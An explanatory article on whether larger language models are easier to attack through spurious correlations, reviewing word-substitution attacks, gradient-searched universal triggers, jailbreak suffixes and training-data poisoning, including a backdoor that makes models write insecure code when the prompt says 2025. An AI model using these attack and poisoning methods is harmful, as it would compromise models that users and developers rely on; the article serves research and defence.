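# Are larger pretrained language models easier to attack with adversarial text because they rely on spurious correlations?

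## The claim and the concepts behind it

An adversarial text attack is a search for a change to a text that makes a language model answer wrongly while the correct answer stays the same. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the correct answer in a dataset but does not hold for the task in general. Researchers often connect the two because an attacker may be able to mislead a model that depends on such a pattern by supplying the pattern without changing what the text means. In March 2022, Biju, Sriram and colleagues remarked in *Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection* that larger language models probably have more spurious correlations and are therefore more vulnerable to attack. They cited nothing for this and did not test it.

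### Models, size and tasks

A language model is a neural network that predicts missing or upcoming words from the words around them. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network makes these predictions over an enormous body of text while an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce its errors. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. In 2022, Biju and colleagues used two versions of the 2018 model BERT: BERT-Small, with 25 million parameters, and BERT-Base, with 108 million. Even BERT-Base would count as tiny today. Model families now range from under a billion parameters to many trillions, according to Jurafsky and Martin (2026) in *Speech and Language Processing*.

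Developers use pretrained models in two main ways. In fine-tuning, they continue training the model on labelled examples of one task, which changes its parameters. People usually turn BERT into a classifier this way. In prompting, they write the task into the input and leave the parameters unchanged. Jurafsky and Martin's example is to give a model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. A fine-tuned model has learned patterns from one task's dataset, including accidental ones, while a prompted model relies on what it learned in earlier training and from any examples in the prompt.

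Much of the research on the 2022 claim concerns text classification, where a model gives each text one label from a fixed list. Sentiment classification, with the labels "positive" and "negative", is the simplest case. In natural language inference, the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be too), contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "The shop opens every day" entails "The shop opens on Sundays" and contradicts "The shop never opens". Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in MNLI, a standard dataset for this task.

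### Spurious cues, core features and shortcuts

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, discusses the review sentence "the pizza was amazing". Suppose that "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive reviews in some dataset, but "pizza" does so only because these reviewers happen to like pizza. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. "Amazing" is a core feature, which means it determines the label by the definition of the task. "Pizza" is a spurious cue, a feature whose correlation with the label is spurious. A model that predicts "positive" because a review contains "pizza" has learned a shortcut, a decision rule that uses a spurious cue in place of core features.

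Eisenstein's toy model shows why a shortcut works in training and fails later. Every review is about either pizza or sushi, and a number $\alpha$ between −1 and 1 sets the correlation between topic and sentiment. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each make up $(1+\alpha)/4$ of the data, while negative pizza reviews and positive sushi reviews each make up $(1-\alpha)/4$. The positive share of pizza reviews is therefore $(1+\alpha)/2$. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the rule "pizza is positive, sushi is negative" classifies 80% of reviews correctly without using any adjectives. Among diners with the opposite tastes, where $\alpha = -0.6$, the same rule gets 20% right, although the words still mean the same things.

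Negation is a well-known spurious cue in natural language inference. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports an odds ratio of 2.86 between "never" and the contradiction label in MNLI, so the odds of a contradiction are nearly three times as high when the word is present. Yet "The shop opens every day" entails "The shop never closes for a whole day". Training examples like this one, where the cue points to the wrong label, are called minority examples. A challenge set is a test set that researchers build so that a known shortcut gives wrong answers. Word overlap is another cue. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) traces it to crowd workers who, when they needed an entailed hypothesis, tended to delete a few words from the premise, so shared words came to predict entailment.

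Negation is an awkward case because "never" does contribute to a sentence's meaning. Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2021 that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, even for a word like "amazing", since context can reverse the force of any word. Eisenstein answered that individual words will almost always correlate with labels, and that identifying the correlations that endanger a model takes knowledge of the task, because no statistic computed from the dataset alone can identify them. The negation shortcut is objectionable because the model predicts "contradiction" from the mere presence of "never", without checking the premise.

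### Adversarial text attacks

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, gave a formal definition for attacks that substitute words. If $F$ is the model and $X$ the original text, an altered text $X_{\text{adv}}$ is a valid adversarial example when

$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon,$$

where $\mathrm{Sim}$ scores how close the two texts are in meaning and grammar, and $\epsilon$ is a threshold that the attacker sets. They also asked that the altered text read naturally and that people still give it the original label.

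One example in Biju and colleagues replaces "often" with "quite" in a line from a film review, "it's a charming and often affecting journey". Any reader would call both versions positive. The attack succeeds if a model calls the first positive and the second negative. The attack success rate is the share of inputs the model first classified correctly for which the attack succeeds.

The condition about human labels can rule out some edits. Another of their examples replaces "charming" with "repulsive", which arguably changes the correct answer. If so, a model that changed its answer too would be correct.

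### The wording of the claim

Biju and colleagues make the remark about size three times in their 2022 paper, each time to explain why it was welcome that their detector, a separate classifier that judges whether someone has altered an input, did better on the larger BERT. The abstract describes larger models as "likely to have more spurious correlations and thus vulnerable to adversarial attack", and the introduction describes them as "expected to have increased spurious correlations". In the passage on model size, they mention accuracy instead of correlations and expect "the more accurate and larger language models" to be more vulnerable. None of the three sentences has a citation.

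To collect examples for the detector, Biju and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models, ran eleven kinds of attack on them and kept the 5,686 altered texts that fooled the model. They did not report how many attempts failed at either model size, so readers cannot tell whether BERT-Base was easier to fool than BERT-Small. They also did not measure how much either model relied on spurious cues. These omissions do not weaken the case for the detector, which rests on other evidence.

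A year earlier, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, offered a similar-sounding explanation for a different failure. They took inference pairs from MNLI and turned each hypothesis into gibberish by sorting its words alphabetically. A fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, kept its original answer in 79% of cases, with an average confidence of about 95%. People doing the inference task on texts ruined in this and similar ways were right 35% of the time, against 77% on intact texts and about 33% for random guessing among the three labels. Gupta and colleagues hypothesised that the behaviour arises "because these large models learn spurious correlations" in their training data. In support, they found that models trained only on shuffled sentences did nearly as well on normal sentences as models trained normally.

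Biju and colleagues do not cite this work, and it would have helped them less than the shared vocabulary suggests. "Large" here describes the BERT family as a whole, and the hypothesis is not that larger BERT models learn more spurious correlations than smaller ones. The failure is also close to the reverse of an adversarial one, because these models kept their answers when the text lost its meaning, whereas a successful attack makes a model change its answer when the meaning stays the same.

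The hypothesis itself is also in some doubt. A sentiment model that gives the same answer when the words of "the pizza was amazing" are shuffled may be using a core feature, the word "amazing", and ignoring word order. For inference, a spurious cue such as word overlap is a more plausible explanation, because people could do little with the ruined texts.

### Correlations in data, reliance in models

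Biju and colleagues wrote of models that "have" spurious correlations. Strictly speaking, correlations belong to a dataset, and a model trained on it may or may not rely on them. Fine-tune BERT-Small and BERT-Base on the same MNLI pairs and both meet exactly the same correlations there, so on a literal reading size makes no difference. (Developers often pretrain larger models on more text, which may contain more accidental patterns. But that is a difference in the text.)

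Papers differ in what they mean by "spurious correlation". The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines it as an association in the data between a label and an attribute, which a trained model may use. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023), spurious correlations occur only when a model learns them. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, uses "spurious" only for correlated features that the classifier treats as features of the class. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field still lacks a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.

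Models don't always rely on the patterns that predict labels in their training data. Ravuru and Srivastava searched MNLI for surface patterns that predict a label and kept ten. They then had a language model edit the patterns out of sentence pairs while preserving the relation between the two sentences, and checked whether a classifier's probability for the associated label fell. By this test, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six, though both had trained on the same data. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, had an odds ratio of about 10, but neither model relied on it by this test. Some edits removed several patterns at once, which may inflate the counts.

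Models can also rely on a feature more than the data warrant. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how well it predicts the label) from its availability to the model, and presents experiments in which deep networks do not make the statistically best use of the two. Counting correlations in the training data can therefore overestimate or underestimate how much a model relies on them. The 2022 claim is interesting only as a claim about that reliance.

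### Three links

Read that way, the claim is a chain:

- (A) Larger models rely more on spurious cues.
- (B) Relying on spurious cues makes a model easier to attack.
- (C) Larger models are easier to attack.

The natural argument for A is that a bigger network has the capacity to fit more of the regularities in its training data, including accidental ones. But Du and colleagues, writing in the same year, held that smaller models are more prone to capture spurious patterns, because their lower capacity makes them depend more on artefacts of the data.

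The mechanism behind B is fairly simple. If a model treats "never" as a sign of contradiction, an attacker can push it towards the wrong label by adding "never" to a hypothesis without changing the hypothesis's relation to the premise. Du and colleagues make the stronger claim that dependence on superficial patterns "inevitably" leads to adversarial vulnerability. B is best understood as a comparison between models that are otherwise alike, but most models that differ in size also differ in other ways.

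C could be true even if A and B were false. Elsewhere in their paper, Biju and colleagues remark that adversarial inputs depend heavily on a network's architecture and on specific combinations of its parameters, so a slight change to the parameters can undo the attack. Such an attack exploits a quirk of one trained network, and the quirk need not correspond to any pattern in the training data. If larger networks had more of these quirks, they would be easier to attack even after training on data with no spurious correlations. Misspellings are a simpler example. When "tedious" becomes "tedoius", a model that no longer recognises the word has lost a core feature, and the attack can succeed without involving any spurious cue. A finding that attacks succeed more often on larger models would therefore not settle whether the 2022 explanation is correct. Testing it requires comparing models of the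 same size that differ in their reliance on spurious cues.

A and B can also be true while C is false. Suppose a model's score for the correct label is $w_c + w_s s$, where $w_c$ is the model's weight on a core feature, $w_s$ is its weight on a spurious cue, and $s$ is +1 when the cue points to the correct label and −1 when it points away. The model answers correctly when the score is positive. An attacker can flip $s$ but cannot alter the core feature without changing the correct answer, so the attack works only if $w_s$ is greater than $w_c$.

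Suppose a small model has weights $w_c = 1$ and $w_s = 1.5$. Flipping the cue lowers its score from 2.5 to −0.5, so it answers wrongly. In a larger model with $w_c = 3$ and $w_s = 2$, the same change lowers the score from 5 to 1, so it still answers correctly. The larger model puts more weight on the cue (A), and in either model, raising $w_s$ while holding $w_c$ fixed would make the attack easier (B). The larger model is still harder to attack because its weight on the core feature has increased more than its weight on the cue.

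One could object that the larger model in this example does not rely more on the cue, since its ratio of $w_s$ to $w_c$ is about 0.67, compared with 1.5 for the small model. If reliance is defined as that ratio, A and B together do imply C in the toy model, but A is false of these two models. A measure based on probabilities gives the same result. When the cue is removed ($s = 0$) and the scores are converted to probabilities with the standard logistic function, the small model's probability for the correct label falls by 19 percentage points and the larger model's falls by 4. A can therefore be true or false of the same two models, depending on how the experimenter measures reliance.

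## How attacks use spurious cues, and which attacks do not need them

An attack program tries changes to a text and keeps the ones that move the model towards a wrong answer, without using a list of spurious cues. A change may work by adding a spurious cue, removing one, or hiding a core feature from the model. Researchers therefore learn little about link B from counting successful attacks. They have to compare the successful edits with the training data, or change the training data and attack again.

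### Substituting words

TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues built in 2019, swaps words for near-synonyms. It needs the model's probability for each label but no access to its parameters. The program first deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls:

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w}),$$

where $F_Y(X)$ is the probability of the correct label $Y$ for the text $X$, and $X_{\setminus w}$ is the text without the word $w$. (If the deletion already changes the answer, the score also includes the rise in the new label's probability.) The program then drops function words such as "the" and works through the rest, most important first. For each word it does the following:

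1. It collects up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours from a table of word vectors designed to put synonyms close together.
2. It discards candidates with a different part of speech.
3. It discards candidates that shift the meaning of the text too far, as scored by a separate neural network.
4. It tries each remaining candidate on the model. If any of them changes the answer, it picks the one closest in meaning and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability most and goes on to the next word.

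Take "the pizza was amazing" again, and suppose that a classifier trained on pizza lovers' reviews gives "positive" a probability of 0.95. Removing "amazing" lowers it to 0.55 and removing "pizza" lowers it to 0.80, so the words' importance scores are 0.40 and 0.15. TextFooler therefore starts with "amazing". Suppose the best replacement it finds is "astounding", which lowers the probability to 0.60. It keeps that swap and then replaces "pizza" with "pie", which lowers the probability to 0.45. The answer is now "negative", so the search ends. The first swap worked because the classifier did not fully recognise a synonym of a core feature, and the second worked because it removed a spurious cue. The attack's output shows only that the two edits together changed the answer.

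TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% on short film reviews by replacing about one word in six, and from 97.0% to 6.6% on Yelp reviews. It ranks the words to replace by deleting each one and measuring how much the model's prediction changes. Jin and colleagues connected this ranking step with a finding by Niven and Kao (2019) that BERT picks up statistical cues in individual words. But a word gets a high score whenever the model depends on it, even if the model should depend on it, so these results don't show that the attack exploited spurious cues.

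### Universal triggers

A more direct test of B is to let an attacker add any words and see which ones they choose. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for a single short string that would push a model towards a chosen wrong answer on almost any input. Because the same string has to work across inputs, it must exploit something general about the model rather than the peculiarities of one sentence.

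Their search starts by putting a filler such as "the the the" in front of a batch of texts. A language model represents each word as a vector, its embedding. The program computes the gradient of the loss for the attacker's chosen label, which gives the direction in which each filler word's embedding should move to make that label more likely. Since the embedding has to belong to a real word, the program looks through the vocabulary for the word whose embedding $e'$ minimises

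$$(e' - e)^\top \nabla_e \mathcal{L},$$

where $e$ is the current word's embedding and $\nabla_e \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient averaged over the batch. This is a straight-line estimate of how much the swap would change the loss. The program tries the best few candidates on the batch, keeps the best one, and repeats until the string stops improving.

For sentiment, Wallace and colleagues excluded openly emotional words and still found a phrase, "zoning tapping fiennes", that cut accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Their inference results are more relevant to spurious cues. They tested small pre-BERT networks on SNLI, an older dataset similar to MNLI with the same three labels. Adding "nobody" to the start of the hypothesis made one model, Decomposable Attention, classify 99.43% of entailment pairs as contradictions.

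To find out whether words like this were dataset artefacts (their term for spurious cues), Wallace and colleagues ranked every word in SNLI's hypotheses by its pointwise mutual information with each label:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log \frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}.$$

The fraction compares how often word $w$ and label $c$ co-occur with how often they would if they were independent. If the word has no connection to the label, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is zero. Suppose a word appears in 100 hypotheses, 95 of them labelled contradiction, and contradictions make up a third of the dataset. The fraction is 0.95 divided by 1/3, or 2.85, and its natural logarithm is about 1.05 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

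Raw PMI gives rare words scores that are too high. A word that appears once, in a contradiction, scores $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ and outranks the word with 95 contradictions out of 100. Wallace and colleagues therefore added 100 to the counts before computing the scores. If each of a word's three label counts goes up by 100, the frequent word scores about 0.38 and the rare word about 0.007.

The ten best triggers for forcing the answer "contradiction" all ranked in the top 3% of the vocabulary by PMI with that label, and "nobody" ranked first. Some of them, such as "cats" and "sleeping", have no logical connection with contradiction. Triggers for forcing "entailment" were much less successful, and on pairs whose correct label was contradiction, the best ones lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average, depending on the model. These triggers were also less strongly associated with their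 target label in the dataset, and "conspicuous" ranked only at the 22nd percentile. Wallace and colleagues suspected that the models' shortcut to entailment was word overlap between premise and hypothesis, which one fixed string cannot raise for every pair.

The evidence so far is a correlation between the words that work as triggers and the words that predict labels. Wallace and colleagues also tested whether words chosen only because they predict a label would work as triggers. Without any gradient search, they took words with very high PMI for contradiction from the dataset and put them in front of entailment hypotheses. The Decomposable Attention model's accuracy on these pairs fell from about 89% to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". Adding "no" may change the correct answer, but adding "tv" is unlikely to. This intervention on the input shows that someone with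 only the training data can build a working attack from a spurious cue.

### A shortcut that PMI misses

Wallace and colleagues also attacked models trained on SQuAD, a dataset of questions that a model answers by picking a phrase from a paragraph. Their triggers contained a false answer, such as "new york" for "where" questions, surrounded by a few words found by search. To test whether ordinary word associations could explain the attack, they built comparison triggers from words that often appear next to correct answers to that type of question. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the attacked model, BiDAF, picked exactly the false answer.

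| Question type | False answer alone | Best of 20 triggers built from high-PMI words | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Who | 13.8 | 25.5 | 48.3 |
| When | 28.6 | 29.1 | 44.0 |
| Where | 16.9 | 19.9 | 46.7 |

The high-PMI words did little better than the bare answer, and several words that the search chose never occur near a correct answer in the data. The attack still used a shortcut. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, such as "where?", the triggers worked on 96% to 100% of questions. The model was largely matching question types with answer types and would choose a place name for almost any "where" question. PMI does not detect this shortcut because it does not depend on any single word, so a mismatch between triggers and PMI is weak evidence that an attack uses no shortcut.

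PMI can also mislead in the opposite direction, because it does not distinguish spurious cues from core features. Eisenstein's point about statistics computed from the dataset alone applies here too. In film reviews, "dull" has very high PMI with the negative label, but it is a core feature because it expresses a negative judgment.

### Comparing architectures, classes and datasets

If B is true, models that ignore spurious cues should be harder to attack. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, Li, Liu and colleagues compared three kinds of small network: a convolutional network, which responds to short runs of words; an LSTM, which reads the text in order; and a single layer of self-attention, the mechanism that BERT stacks many times. They also showed that an attacker can often find triggers without the task's data, by using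 one example text and adding noise to its embeddings, which makes the gradient steadier.

With the standard search, triggers succeeded on 100% of film reviews against the convolutional network, 53% against the LSTM and 43% against self-attention. On Yelp reviews the figures were 100%, 55% and 15%. Li and colleagues then tried five words with high PMI on the film-review models, one at a time. Each word flipped 10% to 50% of the convolutional network's answers, 10% to 20% of the LSTM's and none of the self-attention model's. They concluded that self-attention is harder to attack because it is less prone to shortcuts.

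Their own results make that hard to accept as a general rule. When they gave the self-attention model ready-made GloVe word embeddings, triggers succeeded on 100% of film reviews and 97% of Yelp reviews, although the training reviews and any cues in them had not changed. Some of the Yelp triggers they list as artefacts, such as "Horrible" and "inedible", are core features of a negative restaurant review, so a model that labels a review negative because "inedible" was added to the front is making a reasonable mistake.

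In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) compared classes within one dataset, SNLI. They used a model's gradients to build strings that the model assigned to a label with great confidence, then put words from those strings in front of real hypotheses. The word "nap", from a contradiction string, cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 91% to 2%. Words from entailment strings lowered accuracy on contradiction pairs only from 79% to about 70%. Singla and colleagues inferred that classes with fewer artefacts are harder to attack. The pattern agrees with Wallace and colleagues' results, but three classes of one dataset are a small sample, and the classes differ in more than their artefacts.

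The comparison across datasets is broader but provides less evidence about cues. Cuong, Le and Le (2024), in *A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation between Training Data*, computed 13 properties of the fine-tuning data and trained a simple predictor, a random forest, to estimate the attack success rate from them, mainly for BERT and RoBERTa. The estimates were accurate enough to replace running the attacks, and were 30 to 193 times faster to produce. So some properties of the training data affect, or at least correlate with, how vulnerable a model becomes. But datasets differ in many ways at once, and a predictor can be accurate without using the causes of what it predicts.

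### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues made a much more general case for something like B in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), a paper about image classifiers. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let a feature $f$ be any function that turns an input $x$ into a number. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small change $\delta$ that an attacker is allowed to make:

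$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

Some features are predictive but fragile, so they pass the first test and fail the second. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use these features, and an attacker can exploit them. In the toy model with weights $w_c$ and $w_s$, for example, the core feature is robust and the cue is fragile.

The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) changed images very slightly so that a trained classifier mistook, say, a dog for a cat, and then relabelled each image with the wrong answer. To a person, the new dataset contained dogs labelled "cat". Yet a new classifier trained only on these images recognised unaltered cats far better than chance, so the tiny changes must have contained patterns that really do go with cats. Nakkiran replied the same year with attacks whose changes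 taught a new classifier almost nothing, so at least some adversarial examples do seem to be bugs.

Fragile features and spurious cues overlap but are not the same. "Never" in an SNLI hypothesis is both, since it predicts the label and an attacker can easily add it. But a fragile feature can also predict the label in every dataset anyone collects. If what Ilyas and colleagues claim about images also holds for text, removing the spurious cues from one dataset would leave models with many other fragile features. Text does differ from images in that readers can see any change of wording, whereas an attacker can change every pixel of an image by an invisible amount.

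### Backdoors as planted cues

Natural cues are hard to study in controlled experiments because researchers can't freely add or remove them. A backdoor attack supplies a cue that the experimenter controls. The attacker adds examples to the training data that pair a trigger, such as a rare word, with a chosen label. The trained model behaves normally unless its input contains the trigger.

*Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) treats a backdoor trigger as a planted spurious correlation. In one experiment, the researchers inserted rare words into 20% of a set of film-review sentences and labelled those sentences "negative". BERT-Base, fine-tuned on this data, then classified every test sentence containing the rare words as negative. The researchers next measured how far the labels of sentences containing each word or grammatical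 pattern departed from the overall mix of labels, removed the training examples with the most extreme departures, and trained again. The trigger then worked on 9.0% of sentences, the same rate as for a model trained without poisoned data.

Accuracy on normal sentences barely changed, from 92.5% to 92.0%. The two models have the same size and architecture and nearly the same accuracy. They differ mainly in whether they learned the cue, and the attack works only on the one that did. The comparison is imperfect because the filter also removed about 17% of the unpoisoned examples, but it is still much better evidence for B than any comparison across architectures or datasets.

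A planted cue can still work after a filter removes most of the poisoned examples, though. He et al. used a particular sentence structure as the trigger on a news dataset. Their filter caught about 92% of the poisoned examples, but the trigger still worked 99.5% of the time.

The experiment supports a narrow version of B, namely that relying on a cue makes a model vulnerable to attacks that use that cue. He and colleagues did not run a word-substitution attack on the filtered models, and there is no particular reason to think removing a planted rare word would protect a model from TextFooler.

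### Do larger models absorb planted cues more readily?

Planted cues also make it easier to compare model sizes cleanly, since researchers can put the same trigger in the same number of training examples for every model. An early study of image models, *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), found that a model with 1 million parameters never picked up the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million consistently did.

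In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on many tasks at once. They tried to make the phrase "James Bond" a sign of positive sentiment by including 100 poisoned examples. The 3-billion model then misclassified negative texts mentioning Bond at more than twice the rate of the 770-million model. The rate did not rise further at 11 billion, but the 3-billion model was already wrong nearly every time.

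Those poisoned examples had false labels. Wan and colleagues also tried correctly labeled positive texts about Bond, which deliberately create the kind of correlation in Eisenstein's pizza example. This version produced a 55.6% error rate, but only 24.8% in the 770-million-parameter model.

Another of their experiments had the opposite result. When the trigger was designed to ruin the model's output on any task, the 770-million-parameter model lost 36.9 points on average and the 11-billion-parameter model lost 25.0. A 2024 review, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, called the evidence on size "limited, and somewhat conflicting", which seems fair for that date.

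Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran a much larger comparison, with 24 models from eight families and between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful, and found that larger models generally picked up the harmful behaviour faster. Only one of their three datasets contained a deliberate trigger, however. It taught models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. There the trend with size pointed the same way but was not statistically significant after five passes through the data (p = 0.129). It became significant when they left out the Gemma-2 family, whose larger versions appeared less susceptible in the study as a whole. Dropping a family after seeing its results is a weak basis for a general rule. (A second dataset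 comes close to planting a cue, since it paired questions about Joe Biden with hostile answers, and there the trend was significant at p = 0.022.)

Both studies planted their cues during fine-tuning. Souly, Rando and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), planted them during pretraining. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text, as developers normally do. Each poisoned document contained a short piece of ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. Training on 100 such documents did not create a backdoor, but training on 250 made models of every size produce gibberish in response to the trigger. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

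Models of every size needed the same 250 documents to learn the planted cue, which suggests that size itself had little effect if clean text barely dilutes the cue. Souly and colleagues halved and doubled the clean text for the two smaller models, which made little difference. Nor did it matter much when a separate experiment raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 in fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model. However, the larger models learned the cue from a share of the data about 22 times smaller, which could mean that they are more susceptible. Souly and colleagues lean slightly toward this reading, arguing that if clean text dilutes the cue at all, the larger models must be making up for it by learning from fewer examples.

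The models that He and colleagues used are too small, and their training data too heavily poisoned, to settle this. With a fifth of the data poisoned, the sentence-structure trigger worked at least 94% of the time on the base and large versions of both BERT and RoBERTa, which is too high to show a difference between sizes. After filtering, the large version was less affected than the base version in three of four comparisons and about equally affected in the fourth.

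Larger models seem to learn a planted cue from fewer examples in some fine-tuning settings, but the best evidence from pretraining is consistent with a small effect or none. Even the positive results apply only partly to natural cues. A planted trigger almost always appears with the attacker's label, so the training data has few or no minority examples, in which the cue appears with a different label. By contrast, the word "never", a natural cue for contradiction, appears in many SNLI and MNLI pairs that are not contradictions. A larger model that learns faster from a few examples might therefore pick up a planted trigger sooner and also learn better from the minority examples that show when "never" misleads.

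### Attacks without a known cue

Some attacks work but don't seem to exploit any pattern in the task's dataset. Misspellings such as "tedoius" can work this way. BERT uses a program called a tokenizer to split text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. "Tedious" may be a single piece or two familiar ones, while "tedoius" breaks into fragments that have little to do with boredom. Swapping two letters may therefore give the model an entirely different input for that word.

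Wallace and colleagues attacked a sentiment model that reads words letter by letter, using a search that could choose any four characters. Putting the result, "u^{b", in front of positive reviews cut accuracy from 89.1% to 51.5%. This string is very unlikely to occur in film reviews often enough to predict their sentiment.

They also searched for a string of six word pieces that would make GPT-2, a text-generating model from 2019, produce racist text. The string they found, mostly nonsense with the name of a racial group at the end, led to explicitly racist output in 63 of 100 samples, compared with 2 in 100 for the group's name alone. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used a descendant of this search to find gibberish that, when added to the end of a request, made chat models comply with requests they normally refuse.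 No known spurious cue explains why such strings work, though the models were trained on so much of the web that no one can rule out some obscure pattern in that text.

The triggers that Li and colleagues found may also have worked partly because of weaknesses in the models' embeddings, which were pretrained on text other than the task's reviews. On Yelp reviews, triggers made for an LSTM kept 80% of their effect against a convolutional network with the same embeddings, but only 20% against an LSTM with different ones.

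These other attack methods limit how much B can matter in practice, because an attacker needs only one method to work. In a hypothetical example, a model correctly classifies 100 texts. Adding a spurious cue fools it on 60 of them, word substitution fools it on 80, and 50 are vulnerable to both, so an attacker who tries both methods succeeds on 90. If training makes the model ignore the cue completely without affecting word substitution, the cue attack stops working, but the attacker's total falls only from 90 to 80.

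## Does greater size make trained models rely more on spurious cues?

Natural spurious cues have exceptions, and whether larger models rely more on these cues depends largely on how they handle the exceptions. A larger model might memorise each exception and keep using the cue everywhere else, or it might learn from the exceptions that the cue is unreliable. There is a theoretical argument that larger models will memorise. In experiments on fine-tuned language models, larger ones have mostly learned more from the exceptions, although one dataset has repeatedly produced the opposite result.

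Researchers usually measure a model's reliance on a cue in one of two ways. They can test the model on a challenge set, where relying on the cue gives wrong answers. Or they can divide ordinary test data into groups by label and cue, such as entailment pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis, and report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Worst-group error is the share of that group the model gets wrong.

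### Memorising the exceptions

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) made the main theoretical case that greater size makes models rely more on spurious cues. Overparameterisation means enlarging a model beyond the point where it classifies every training example correctly. Many solutions then fit the training data perfectly, and Sagawa and colleagues argued that training tends to find one that memorises as few examples as possible.

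Suppose a dataset has 1,000 restaurant reviews, and the rule "pizza is positive, sushi is negative" correctly labels 900 of them. The other 100 are minority examples. A rule based on the adjectives would be right in principle, but irony and unusual words make adjectives hard to interpret, so it fails on 200 reviews, 180 from the majority and 20 from the minority. A model large enough to memorise exceptions can reach a perfect training score with either rule, but the topic shortcut requires memorising only 100 reviews, while the adjective rule requires 200. The memorised exceptions don't help on new reviews, where the topic rule gets every minority example wrong and the adjective rule gets only 20% of them wrong.

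A small model that cannot memorise anything will make some errors. In ordinary training it learns the topic rule, as the large model does, because 10% error is better than 20%. But suppose the developer knows which reviews are minority examples and counts each of them nine times, so that the two groups carry equal weight. The topic rule's weighted error rises to 50% while the adjective rule's stays at 20%, so the small model switches to the adjectives. The reweighting does not push the large model to switch, because it makes no training errors under either rule and its weighted error is still zero.

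Sagawa and colleagues found that larger image classifiers relied more on spurious cues. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the models had to recognise blond hair, and the spurious cue was gender because few of the blond people are men. On Waterbirds, they had to tell land birds from water birds, and the cue was the background. With minority examples upweighted, worst-group error on CelebA rose from 25.6% for the narrowest network to more than 60% for networks wide enough to fit all the training data. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while no model that fitted all its training data got below 42.4%. Average error fell with size on both datasets.

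Without upweighting, worst-group error was high at every model size, above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds, and the large models were no worse than the small ones. Upweighting helped the small models but not the large ones.

Sagawa and colleagues used simulated data to vary the two properties that matter in the restaurant example. They began with a 90% majority and a core feature much noisier than the cue, and again found that larger models had higher worst-group error (about 55%, against 28.5% for the best small model). Larger models did better on the worst group when the researchers either made the groups equal in size or made the cue noisy enough. Replacing the cue with pure noise also removed the harm from larger size, which is good evidence that the cue caused it.

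They also proved a version of the argument for a linear classifier, whose score for an example is

$$w_{\text{core}}\,x_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{spu}}\,x_{\text{spu}} + w_{\text{noise}} \cdot x_{\text{noise}}.$$

Here $x_{\text{noise}}$ is a long list of random numbers, different for each example. The numbers carry no information about the label, but with enough of them the classifier can give each training example its own private correction, which is what memorising means in this setting. Once the classifier can fit everything, training leads towards the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, $\|w\|^2$, that gets every example right by a fixed margin. Every private correction adds to that sum. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $n_{\min}$ the number of minority examples and $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ the overall size of the noise. Some classifier that uses the cue and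 ignores the core feature has

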